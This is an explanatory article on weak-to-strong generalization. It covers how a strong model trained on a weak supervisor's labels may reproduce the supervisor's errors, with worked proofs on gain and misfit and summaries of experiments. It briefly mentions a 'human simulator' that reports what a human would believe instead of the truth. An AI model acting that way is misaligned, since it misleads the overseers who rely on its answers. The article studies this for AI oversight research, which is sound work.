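# When a strong model encodes both the truth and its weak supervisor's answers

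## What does it mean to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels?

Weak-to-strong training teaches a machine-learning model a task when the only labels (the answers to the training examples) come from a less capable person or model. The less capable party is the weak supervisor, and the model being trained is the strong model. Some of the supervisor's answers are wrong, and nobody marks which. The strong model is strong because it was pretrained on a large body of text or images, from which it formed internal features before being trained on the task. The aim is for the strong model to become more accurate than its supervisor.

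Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a problem that is hard to study directly. Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. No rater can reliably judge whether a million lines of complicated model-written code do what the user wanted or are safe to run. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the human rater and a much larger one takes the place of the future system. The experimenters have the true answers, but they keep them out of the weak-label training and use them afterwards to score the result.

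### Representations, heads and directions

Take a small invented task. The input $x$ is a photograph of a crate of fruit, and the task is to give the weight of the fruit in kilograms. Suppose that pretraining has left the strong model with three internal features for each photograph: the number of apples, the number of pears, and a constant 1. Together these numbers are the representation, $h(x)$. For a crate of 20 apples and 10 pears, $h(x) = (20, 10, 1)$. (Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and few of them have so tidy a meaning.)

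In the simplest version of weak-to-strong training, the representation $h(x)$ is frozen after pretraining. Training adjusts only a head, which has one weight per feature and outputs the weighted sum $w \cdot h(x)$. If an apple weighs 0.2 kg and a pear 0.3 kg, the weights $w = (0.2, 0.3, 0)$ give the right answer for every crate. Researchers also call the weight vector $w$ a direction, because the output rises as $h(x)$ moves along it and stays the same when $h(x)$ moves at right angles to it. A direction whose head gives the true answer is called a truth direction.

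A quantity is linearly decodable if some linear head computes it from the representation, as one can for the weight of the fruit. Not every quantity is linearly decodable. Suppose crates come in only four kinds, with 10 or 20 apples and 10 or 20 pears. No linear head outputs 1 for the fullest kind and 0 for the other three, because any weighted sum that gives 0 for those three also gives 0 for the fullest. The representation still contains the information, and a nonlinear function could extract it. In real models, linear decodability is a matter of degree, usually measured by the accuracy of the best linear head anyone can fit.

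### The true answer, the supervisor's answer and the gap between them

Write $f(x)$ for the true answer, $g(x)$ for the weak supervisor's answer, and $e(x) = g(x) - f(x)$ for the supervisor's error. Say that the supervisor of the fruit task judges by eye. The three emptier kinds of crate give no trouble, but in the fullest kind some of the fruit is out of sight, and the supervisor puts it at 6 kg when the truth is 10. The four kinds are equally common. Fitting a head to the supervisor's answers by least squares (choosing the weights that make the average squared difference from $g$ as small as possible) gives the last column:

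| Apples, pears | True weight $f$ | Supervisor's answer $g$ | Error $e$ | Head fitted to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 20, 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 20 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 20, 20 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 7 |

The fitted weights are $(0, 0.1, 5)$, so one bad answer about full crates has taught the head that apples weigh nothing. Even so, the head is a little better than its supervisor. The supervisor's average squared error against the truth is $16/4 = 4$. The head's is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3$. The difference is the gain:

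$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(x) - f(x))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot h(x) - f(x))^2\big] = 4 - 3 = 1,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all inputs. The head also fails to match the labels themselves. It is off by 1 kg on every kind of crate, and this remaining error is the misfit:

$$\text{misfit} = \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot h(x) - g(x))^2\big] = 1.$$

These squared-error definitions of gain and misfit follow Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Gain and misfit are equal here for a geometric reason, which also determines when a head copies its supervisor exactly. For classification tasks, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, replace squared error with cross-entropy and a related measure of distance between probabilities. They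 warn that accuracy usually, but not always, improves when those losses do.

### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how much gain was possible. Burns and colleagues therefore train the strong model a second time, on true labels, and treat the result as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that training on weak labels covers:

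$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after weak labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after true labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with true labels. With squared error in place of accuracy, the PGR for the fruit task is 1/4.

One of their experiments fits the frozen-representation setting exactly. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which chose the right one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection for 56.6% of test images. The strong model was a DINO ViT-B/8 network. DINO is a pretraining method from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. It uses no category labels at all, and trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the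 same picture. The resulting network turns each image into 768 numbers. Burns and colleagues froze those numbers, fitted a linear head to AlexNet's labels on 40,000 images, and tested it on 10,000 others. It scored 64.2%. The same kind of head scored 74.9% when they trained it on true labels, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%.$$

Labels that were wrong about 43% of the time had produced a classifier that was wrong about 36% of the time.

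PGR depends on the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy, so a worse classifier can have a higher PGR. Burns and colleagues ran the same experiment with a smaller DINO network, a ResNet-50, which reached only 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels. Its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 57.8%, higher than that of the more accurate ViT-B/8 student. The ceiling in turn depends on how much labelled data is used to train it. Caron and colleagues used ImageNet's own training set and got 80.1% from a linear head on ViT-B/8 features. With that ceiling, the ViT-B/8 student's 64.2% would be a PGR of about 32%. The student's accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the AlexNet experiment with a different loss and a weighted average of 100 heads, and report an accuracy above 64.2% from the same supervisor and the same kind of features.

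PGR can also be negative. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used supervisors trained on clean ImageNet pictures to label corrupted ones (blurred or noisy, for example). The strong model was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR for a pair of small language models. On a set of chat preferences, the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand reached 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. One of the agents' better methods then brought no clear improvement on a production-scale model, so a high PGR for one pair of models and one dataset may not carry over to others.

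### The hope and the worry

The hope is that the strong model already has the answer. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also be able to tell whether code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows", and labels with mistakes may be good enough for that. If the representation is frozen, "knows" means that a truth direction exists in it, at least approximately, and the labels need only single out that direction from the others. The DINO result fits this picture fairly well, since the network had not been trained on any category labels before AlexNet's.

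Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study small two-layer networks whose features, unlike those of a frozen model, change during training. Pretraining has given their strong model a low-dimensional region that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. They prove that training on weak labels is enough to find the direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the region, not on the much larger size of the input. This supports the idea that weak labels can locate knowledge with relatively few examples. However, the theorem assumes a supervisor whose direction is already very nearly right, and it doesn't guarantee that the strong model's direction will be more accurate than the supervisor's. It therefore gives no reason to expect that training will correct a supervisor's systematic mistakes.

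Least squares on weak labels minimizes the distance to $g$. The true answer $f$ doesn't enter the calculation, so a head that reproduced every one of the supervisor's mistakes would get a perfect score. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues discuss both the hope and the worry that a strong model might simply imitate the supervisor, errors included, because training rewards imitation. Earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge had used the term "human simulator" for a model that reports what a human would believe. Burns and colleagues also found signs of imitation in their language models, which agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right.

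In the fruit task, the head reproduced three quarters of the supervisor's squared error. It did not reproduce the remaining quarter only because no weighted sum of apples, pears and a constant can identify the full crates.

### Fitting every input and fitting a sample

The head in the table is a population fit to all four kinds of crate in their true proportions. A population fit minimizes the average squared difference from $g$ over the whole distribution of inputs, as if the supervisor had labelled every input. Real training minimizes the same average over a finite sample of labelled examples.

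Training on a few labels can give a very different head from the population fit. If the supervisor labels just two crates, one with 10 apples and 10 pears (5 kg) and one with 20 apples and 10 pears (7 kg), infinitely many heads fit perfectly, because two labels can't determine three weights. The training procedure then determines which head results. A common choice is the head with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here it is about $(0.2, 0.297, 0.03)$, which is nearly the truth direction and gets all four kinds of crate right to within 0.03 kg. But if the supervisor instead labels the two crates with 20 pears, as 8 and 6 kg, the same rule gives apples a negative weight, and the head's average squared error is about 14, compared with the supervisor's 4. The population fit has an error of 3, which is between the errors of these two heads.

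As the number of labels $n$ grows, the fit to a sample approaches the population fit. Charikar and colleagues prove their main result for the population fit and then extend it to samples, which adds error terms that shrink only as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a case with a sharp boundary, in which the supervisor and the strong model are both linear functions of the same features. The strong model matches the supervisor exactly if there are at least as many labels as features. With fewer labels, it keeps only part of the supervisor's weight vector, so it loses some of the truth along with some of the error.

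Claims about weak-to-strong training often hold for one kind of fit and fail for the other. Burns and colleagues write that with infinite training data, a plain fit to weak labels should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, and that this doesn't happen in real training because it makes only a few passes over limited data. Their prediction of perfect imitation assumes that the fit can reproduce the weak labels. In the fruit task, the head had, in effect, unlimited labels and still didn't become a copy of its supervisor, because $g$ was not linearly decodable from the three features.

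The same question applies to the AlexNet experiment. With 40,000 labelled images and 768 features, the head had about 52 images per feature, so a shortage of labels probably isn't why it didn't fully copy AlexNet. Either some of AlexNet's mistakes are not linearly decodable from DINO's features, or five passes over the images were too few for the head to learn them. The accuracies alone don't show which explanation is right.

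## When does the trained head copy the supervisor exactly?

Suppose pretraining had left the strong model in the fruit task with a fourth feature, equal to 1 for a full crate (20 apples and 20 pears) and 0 for every other crate. The truth direction still exists, as $(0.2, 0.3, 0, 0)$. But the weights $(0.2, 0.3, 0, -4)$ now give 5, 7, 8 and 6 kg, which are the supervisor's four answers. Least squares picks those weights because they match the labels perfectly. Adding the feature therefore raises the head's average squared error against the truth from 3 to 4 and reduces its gain from 1 to 0.

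### The construction and its proof

Let $S$ be the set of all functions $w \cdot h(x)$ that a linear head can compute from the representation. Least squares finds the function $p$ in $S$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[(p(x) - g(x))^2]$. This average is never negative and is zero only if $p$ equals $g$ on every input that can occur. So if $g$ is in $S$, the population fit is $g$ itself.

This proof holds whether or not the true answer $f$ is in $S$. If it is, the truth direction is also a candidate, but its error on the weak labels is $\mathbb{E}[(f - g)^2]$, which is the supervisor's own error. The direction that simulates the supervisor has zero error on those labels, so the gap between the two grows as the supervisor errs more.

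It also makes no difference how strongly the representation expresses either answer. If a feature carries $g$ at a thousandth of its natural size, a weight of 1,000 restores it. (This stops being true when training penalizes large weights, stops early or has few labels.)

Sums and differences of functions in $S$ are also in $S$. Since $e = g - f$, a representation linearly encodes both $f$ and $g$ exactly when it linearly encodes both $f$ and the error $e$. A strong model can therefore copy its supervisor without a dedicated representation of it. In the fruit task, the extra feature was a fact about crates that would be useful for many other purposes. It allowed copying because the supervisor's mistakes happened to follow it.

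### Gain is at least misfit

Charikar and colleagues prove that, under squared error, when the head can't copy its supervisor, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Their theorem covers any convex class of heads, not just linear ones. A class is convex if a weighted average of two heads in the class is also in the class. The theorem assumes that some head in the class gives the true answer, but it assumes nothing about the supervisor.

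The proof treats functions as points in space, with $\langle u, v \rangle = \mathbb{E}[u(x)v(x)]$ and squared length $\|u\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[u(x)^2]$. Let $p$ be the point of the class closest to $g$. Take a small step from $p$ towards the truth, to $p + t(f - p)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Convexity keeps this new point inside the class, so it can't be closer to $g$ than $p$ is:

$$\|p + t(f - p) - g\|^2 \ge \|p - g\|^2.$$

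Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by $t$ leaves $2\langle f - p,\, p - g \rangle + t\|f - p\|^2 \ge 0$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, this becomes $\langle f - p,\, p - g \rangle \ge 0$. Therefore

$$\|f - g\|^2 = \|f - p\|^2 + \|p - g\|^2 + 2\langle f - p,\, p - g \rangle \ge \|f - p\|^2 + \|p - g\|^2.$$

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side has the student's error and the misfit. Subtracting the student's error from both sides gives gain ≥ misfit.

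For linear heads, the inequality becomes an equality. Moving from $p$ directly away from $f$ also stays in $S$, so the same argument gives $\langle f - p,\, p - g \rangle \le 0$. The inner product must therefore be zero, so $f$, $p$ and $g$ form a right triangle and the result reduces to the Pythagorean theorem.

The equality also shows which part of the supervisor's error survives. Split the error into a part inside $S$ and a part at right angles to it, $e = e_{\parallel} + e_{\perp}$. If $f$ is in $S$, the fitted function is $p = f + e_{\parallel}$, so

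$$\text{student's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2, \qquad \text{gain} = \text{misfit} = \|e_{\perp}\|^2.$$

With the original three features, the fruit supervisor's errors on the four kinds of crate were $(0, 0, 0, -4)$. The part of these errors inside $S$ is $(1, -1, -1, -3)$, which gives the head's errors. The part outside $S$ is $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$, and its average square, 1, was the gain.

Once the truth is linearly decodable, the gain is positive if and only if the supervisor's answer is not linearly decodable. Adding more features can then reduce the gain in the population fit but not increase it, because a larger $S$ can leave less of the supervisor's error outside it, and the student could already represent the truth.

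By the theorem, the gain is positive for any closed convex class of heads that contains $f$ and excludes $g$, even if the full set of linear heads contains both. Shrinking the class in this way would therefore prevent exact copying, but we can't tell from the weak labels which restriction would do it.

Charikar and colleagues checked the relation in several experiments. In one, they trained an 8-layer and a 2-layer network on the same synthetic pretraining tasks, froze both, and used heads on the smaller network to supervise heads on the larger one on 100 new tasks. The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. This also held when they passed the head's output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function, which breaks the convexity assumption. Results on real tasks, such as predicting the solubility of molecules, followed the same trend. These results don't contradict the construction, because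 the supervisor computed its answers from a different and poorer representation, so there was no particular reason for those answers to be decodable from the student's.

### When the truth is only partly decodable

Real representations rarely contain the truth exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the corresponding identity for linear heads. Let $A$ be the error that remains after fitting a head to true labels on every input. Then

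$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\perp}\|^2 - A.$$

The student beats its supervisor if and only if the part of the supervisor's error outside $S$ is larger than $A$. If $g$ is decodable and $f$ is not, the two terms cancel and the gain is again zero, because the student copies the supervisor exactly.

A small example of theirs shows that supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students that are better or worse than they are. In two imagined worlds, $A$ is 2 and the supervisor has an average squared error of 5, made up of components of size 4 and 1. In the world they call "filterable", the larger component is outside $S$, so the student's error is $2 + 1 = 3$. In the "imitable" world, the larger component is inside $S$, so the student's error is $2 + 4 = 6$.

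### A two-feature example

The smallest example uses yes-or-no questions. Let the truth $f$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let the supervisor's answer $g$ agree with it 90% of the time, whichever value $f$ takes. When they disagree, the squared difference is 4, so the supervisor's squared error is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$.

If the representation is $h = (f, g)$, the fitted weights are $(0, 1)$. The student gives no weight to the feature that holds the truth, so its error is 0.4 and its gain is 0.

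If the representation is $h = (f)$ alone, the best weight is the average of $fg$, which is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The student outputs $0.8$ or $-0.8$, always with the correct sign, so its squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The misfit and the gain are both $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The remaining $0.04$ is the part of the supervisor's error that lies inside $S$. The supervisor is wrong a tenth of the time, which lowers the student's weight from $1$ to $0.8$.

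Between these two cases lies a representation that encodes the supervisor's answer imperfectly. Let the second feature be $g$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $s$. The part of $g$ that $f$ can't explain, $g - 0.8f$, has variance 0.36. Least squares now has to predict that part from a noisy copy of it. The best weight on the noisy copy is $0.36/(0.36 + s)$, and the variance that remains is both the misfit and the gain:

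$$\text{gain} = \frac{0.36\,s}{0.36 + s}.$$

The table gives the fitted weights for several amounts of noise. The last column assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and an answer counts as right if its sign is correct.

| Noise variance $s$ | Weights on $f$ and noisy $g$ | Student's squared error | Gain | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.08, 0.9 | 0.364 | 0.036 | 90.0% |
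| 0.36 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 93.6% |
| 3.24 | 0.72, 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.324 | 100.0% |
| $g$ absent | 0.8, – | 0.040 | 0.360 | 100% |

The trained head copies the supervisor exactly only if the supervisor's answers can be decoded exactly, which probably never happens in a real network. But copying fades gradually as the encoding gets noisier, and a slightly noisy encoding is nearly as harmful as a perfect one. At $s = 0.04$, the student has a positive gain in squared error but still gets the same questions wrong as its supervisor, to within a few in a million. When the encoding of $g$ is very noisy, the student does nearly as well as it would if $g$ were not encoded.

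In a subtler case, the representation contains the truth $f$ and a flag $c$ that equals 1 when the supervisor is wrong and 0 otherwise. Together these determine the supervisor's answer, $g = f(1 - 2c)$, but no weighted sum of $f$, $c$ and a constant reproduces this product. The best weight on $c$ is zero, so the student has the same error of 0.04 as it would without the flag. A strong model could therefore encode which questions its supervisor gets wrong without making the supervisor easy for a linear head to copy. The signed error does allow copying, because its value when the supervisor is wrong, $-2$ or $+2$, also gives the direction of the mistake. A nonlinear head, or fine-tuning of the whole network, could compute the product from $f$ and $c$.

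### Hard labels and a logistic head

In classification, a head usually outputs a probability, and training minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes low probabilities on the given labels. A logistic head computes a weighted sum and passes it through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Copying is easier if the supervisor gives only hard labels (yes or no), because the weighted sum only has to be positive wherever the supervisor answers yes and negative wherever it answers no, rather than equal the supervisor's answer. Labels that can be split this way are called linearly separable.

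In the original fruit task, the three-feature representation could not copy the supervisor's estimates in kilograms, but it can copy the supervisor's yes-or-no answers exactly, including the mistake. When the question is whether a crate weighs more than 7.5 kg, the true answer is yes for both kinds of crate with 20 pears. The supervisor, who estimates 5, 7, 8 and 6 kg, says yes only for the crate with 10 apples and 20 pears. The weights $(-1, 1, -5)$ give scores of $-5$, $-15$, $5$ and $-5$, so only that crate gets a positive score.

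When a head can separate the training labels, no finite weights minimize the cross-entropy, because doubling the weights of a separating head always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the loss) then drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit, so the head ends up agreeing with every training label. They also prove that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. For $h = (f, g)$, this is $(0, 1)$, the same supervisor-simulating direction that least squares finds. The loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the distance to the final direction falls much more slowly, as $1/\log t$, so the head starts agreeing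 with all the labels long before its direction settles.

In the simplest case where the supervisor's labels are not separable, $h = (f)$, the logistic head learns a weight of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, outputs a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer, and is right every time. But the general guarantee of a gain in squared error doesn't extend to accuracy. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, discuss a theorem that Long and Servedio proved in 2010. It concerns true labels that a linear head can separate, each flipped with the same probability and independently of everything else, so that no representation could encode the errors. On some such datasets, minimizing the logistic loss, or any other loss in a broad convex family, gives a linear head no better than random guessing.

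This doesn't contradict the two-feature example, in which a head could output the truth as exactly $+1$ or $-1$. In Long and Servedio's result, a head can classify every example correctly but can't output those exact values, and some examples lie much closer to the boundary than others. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large weights restores robustness to this kind of noise for most standard losses.

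### Which results survive a change of loss

If some head in the class reproduces $g$, and the loss is smallest only when outputs equal labels, then the population fit is $g$. This holds even if the class is not convex and the loss is not squared error. Guaranteeing a gain requires stronger assumptions.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend this result to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of mismatch that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. KL divergence is not symmetric, and their version requires training to minimize it with the student's probabilities in the first position and the supervisor's in the second, the reverse of ordinary cross-entropy training. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, again provided that the class is convex and contains the truth.

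Logistic heads are not a convex class, because the average of two sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid curve. The paper's remedy is to train a weighted average of $k$ logistic heads, which adds an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The result has a limit, stated explicitly in the paper. If the supervisor is in the student's class, the trained student "will be $f_w$ itself", where $f_w$ is the weak model, and the misfit is zero.

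Their experiments also show a problem with assuming that the truth is decodable. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain on four text datasets. The most likely reason is that $A$ was not zero, since even heads trained on true labels had substantial test loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju then replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model trained on them, which makes the target decodable by definition. Gain and misfit were then much closer.

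Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both assumptions, convexity and a decodable truth. In exchange, their inequality holds on average over random draws of the supervisor and the student, and it has an extra term:

$$\text{expected gain} \ge \text{expected misfit} - \epsilon.$$

The term $\epsilon$ vanishes if the student's answers equal the average answers of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. An exact copy trivially meets this condition. Only one supervisor could have produced it, so the average is just that supervisor's answers, and the misfit and the gain are both zero.

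A positive gain requires a student that blends several possible supervisors. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in a regression example where the supervisor's weights vary randomly with variance $B$, the student is very large, and the number of labels is a fraction $\gamma < 1$ of the number of input dimensions. The misfit then tends to $B(1 - \gamma)$ while $\epsilon$ tends to zero, so the guaranteed gain shrinks to zero as the number of labels approaches the number of dimensions, much as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model. The gain here comes from scarce labels, and blending can remove only the part of the error that varies between possible supervisors, not the mistakes they all share.

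### Which errors a student inherits

The split into $e_{\parallel}$ and $e_{\perp}$ takes the supervisor's error as given. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine where that error comes from when the supervisor is a model with a linear head trained on true labels. They also allow a finite number of labels and a penalty on large weights.

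Their account uses kernels. A model's kernel is a table with one row and one column for each training input, and each entry is the inner product of the representations of two inputs, so it records which inputs the model represents as similar. From each kernel, Xue and colleagues build a matrix that acts as a soft filter on lists of labels. The filter keeps patterns that the model's main features can express and suppresses the rest. Let $P_w$ be the supervisor's filter, $P_s$ the student's, and $y$ the list of true labels for $n$ inputs. The supervisor can learn only $P_w y$, so its error is about $(I - P_w)y$, where $I$ leaves the list unchanged. The student then learns whatever part of this error its own features can express. Their main theorem is that

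$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_s (I - P_w)\, y\big\|^2,$$

where the prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student trained on weak labels and the same model trained on true labels. In words, the student inherits what the supervisor could not learn and the student can.

In one example, the label $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The strong model has one main feature, equal to $y$. The supervisor's main feature is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise. Both models also have a very large number of faint random features. The supervisor's best prediction is about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, so its error combines a shrinkage of the answer, $-0.4y$, with an average square of 0.16, and noise, $0.49\zeta$, with an average square of 0.24. The strong model's main feature can express the shrinkage but not the noise, so the strong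 model's test error is 0.16, compared with the supervisor's 0.4.

The student has so many faint features that it fits the weak labels on its training inputs almost perfectly, including $\zeta$. This overfitting does no harm on new inputs, because the random features used to memorize the labels on one set of inputs contribute almost nothing on another.

By the same formula, if the strong model has a second main feature equal to $\zeta$, $P_s$ passes the supervisor's whole error. The student's test error then rises from 0.16 to 0.4, although the feature that holds the true answer hasn't changed. More generally, a student whose main features include all of its supervisor's main features can express any answer the supervisor gives.

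*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis, using high-dimensional linear regression. The student copies the supervisor's error in the directions it has learned and strongly dampens it in the rest, so it is protected only from errors in directions it hasn't learned.

Because the filters don't involve the labels, Xue and colleagues could turn the formula into a score that predicts a student's error in advance. The score measures how much $P_s(I - P_w)$ can let through in the worst case. They tested it with 150 small transformers as supervisors on molecular tasks, and with 52 language models on text tasks, including some runs that fine-tuned the whole student network. In each setup they fixed the student and varied the supervisor, and the score correlated strongly with the student's test error. This is good evidence that overlap between representations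 matters beyond the frozen setting. The score depends on settings chosen by hand, such as how large a feature must be to count as a main one, and it assumes that the supervisor's errors come from the limits of its features. A human who is biased, careless or deceived might err in other ways, and then only the more general split of $e$ applies.

### Detecting a copy without true labels

Computing the gain requires true answers, but one can compute the misfit without them and, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out, estimate it on held-out inputs. One can therefore test directly whether the supervisor is linearly decodable by fitting a head to plenty of weak labels and checking whether it predicts new ones.

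A test for copying must use new inputs, because agreement on the training set doesn't distinguish harmless memorization from real imitation. In Xue and colleagues' example, the student's error on the weak labels it trained on is nearly zero, which looks like copying. But on new inputs, its error against the supervisor's labels (the misfit) is 0.24, which is the full gain.

If the student agrees with the supervisor on nearly all fresh inputs, it cannot be much more accurate than the supervisor, whether or not the truth is decodable. Their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 99.5% of new ones. Then the student's accuracy is between 89.5% and 90.5%, and it has reproduced at least 95% of the supervisor's mistakes. Measuring agreement does not require clean labels,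 but judging how much the lack of improvement matters requires some idea of the supervisor's accuracy.

Large misfit is harder to interpret, since a student can also disagree with its supervisor because it is worse. Charikar and colleagues produced this case by swapping the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other. The plots mirrored the originals, with the misfit now roughly equal to the accuracy lost. The same reversal appeared without a swap when they pretrained both networks on too little data, because the 8-layer network then learned the poorer representation. Their molecular data show a milder version of the problem. The supervisor's error minus the misfit should be an upper limit on the student's error, but on one solubility dataset it averaged $-0.89$ for one of the supervisors, even though an error can't be negative. The student's actual error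 was 1.39.

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't resolve the ambiguity. They fix the answers of a supervisor and a student, with a misfit of 1 between them, and construct two possible truths, neither fully decodable. The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by 3 under one truth and higher by 1 under the other. Every observation that doesn't involve true answers is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires clean labels or outside knowledge about the truth.

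## What happened in experiments that made the supervisor easy to copy?

Burns and colleagues tested the idea in 2023, before anyone had proved the theorems on gain and misfit. The students in their main experiments had imitated their supervisors poorly, and the researchers suspected that this was a peculiarity of the setup. In an appendix, they therefore compared supervisors designed so that a student could copy them with others that were equally accurate but impossible to copy.

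### Supervisors that use part of the student's representation

The cleanest of these tests used SciQ, a collection of science questions. Each example pairs a question with a candidate answer, and the task is to judge whether the answer is correct. Burns and colleagues ran the examples through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded $d$ internal features for each one. The supervisor and the student were both linear heads, but the supervisor could use only the first $k$ features, while the student could use all $d$. The student could match the supervisor exactly by copying its weights on the first $k$ features and putting zero weight on the rest, so a direction that simulates the supervisor exists for every $k$.

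They trained each supervisor on true labels for 10,000 examples and had it give hard yes-or-no labels to the remaining 13,000. They then fitted the student to those labels using logistic regression, with a light penalty on large weights.

The students did not improve much on their supervisors. On test examples, they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned to predict the supervisors' mistakes on new questions. Agreement was below 100%, probably because of the limited sample and the penalty, which the proof of exact copying does not include.

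For comparison, Burns and colleagues took the true labels and flipped some at random until their error rate matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. The representation and the error rate were the same as before, and the only difference was whether the features could predict the errors.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping various shares of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy those labels had before the flips, but no more.

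When labels mix the supervisor's own errors with random noise, a positive PGR can come entirely from averaging out the noise. Suppose the original supervisor is right 75% of the time and a fifth of its labels are then flipped. The resulting labels are right $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of the time. A student that gets back to 75% gains 10 points over its labels and can have a sizable PGR, even if it makes every mistake the original supervisor made.

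The gain mostly disappeared when the supervisor's features were a subset of the student's, and the linear head alone doesn't explain this. Burns and colleagues also ran weak-to-strong training with linear heads when the supervisor was a head on a smaller model's features, and the results resembled those of full fine-tuning, where students usually beat their supervisors.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

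The next experiment used several language datasets and six sets of weak labels for each. One set came from a real weak model. For the other five, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels and flipped as many as the weak model got wrong, choosing them as follows:

| Labels flipped | Kind of supervisor error it imitates |
|---|---|
| At random | Pure noise |
| On the longest prompts | A simple bias |
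| On the shortest prompts | A simple bias |
| Where the strong model, trained on true labels, is least confident | Mistakes on hard questions |
| Where that model is most confidently correct | Labels that contradict what the student knows best |

PGR varied widely between the six sets of labels, even though all six had the same accuracy. The training curves help explain this. With labels from a real weak model, the student often generalized well at first, then learned the weak model's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student started learning them much sooner. With random errors, generalization often kept improving throughout training, since the errors had no pattern to learn.

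The result for long prompts is a little worse than the linear theory suggests. Prompt length only indicates when the supervisor is wrong, which is not enough for a linear head to copy the supervisor. It can be enough when the whole network is fine-tuned, which is Burns and colleagues' usual method. A bias that is easy to describe is probably easy for a fine-tuned student to copy, whether or not a linear head on the original features could copy it.

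Burns and colleagues warn against reading much into the favourable cases, because an experimenter can get good generalization by making the supervisor's errors random, which human errors are not.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's verdict to the end of every prompt ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect"), followed by the question "What do you think?" The student could then match the weak model's labels by repeating one word.

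| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. Most of its benefit disappeared, but it still helped on several tasks, which is why the spread is large.

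Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to a controlled test of the central claim for fine-tuned language models. The added sentence only made the supervisor's answer available, without removing anything the student knew about the task, and the gain fell to about zero.

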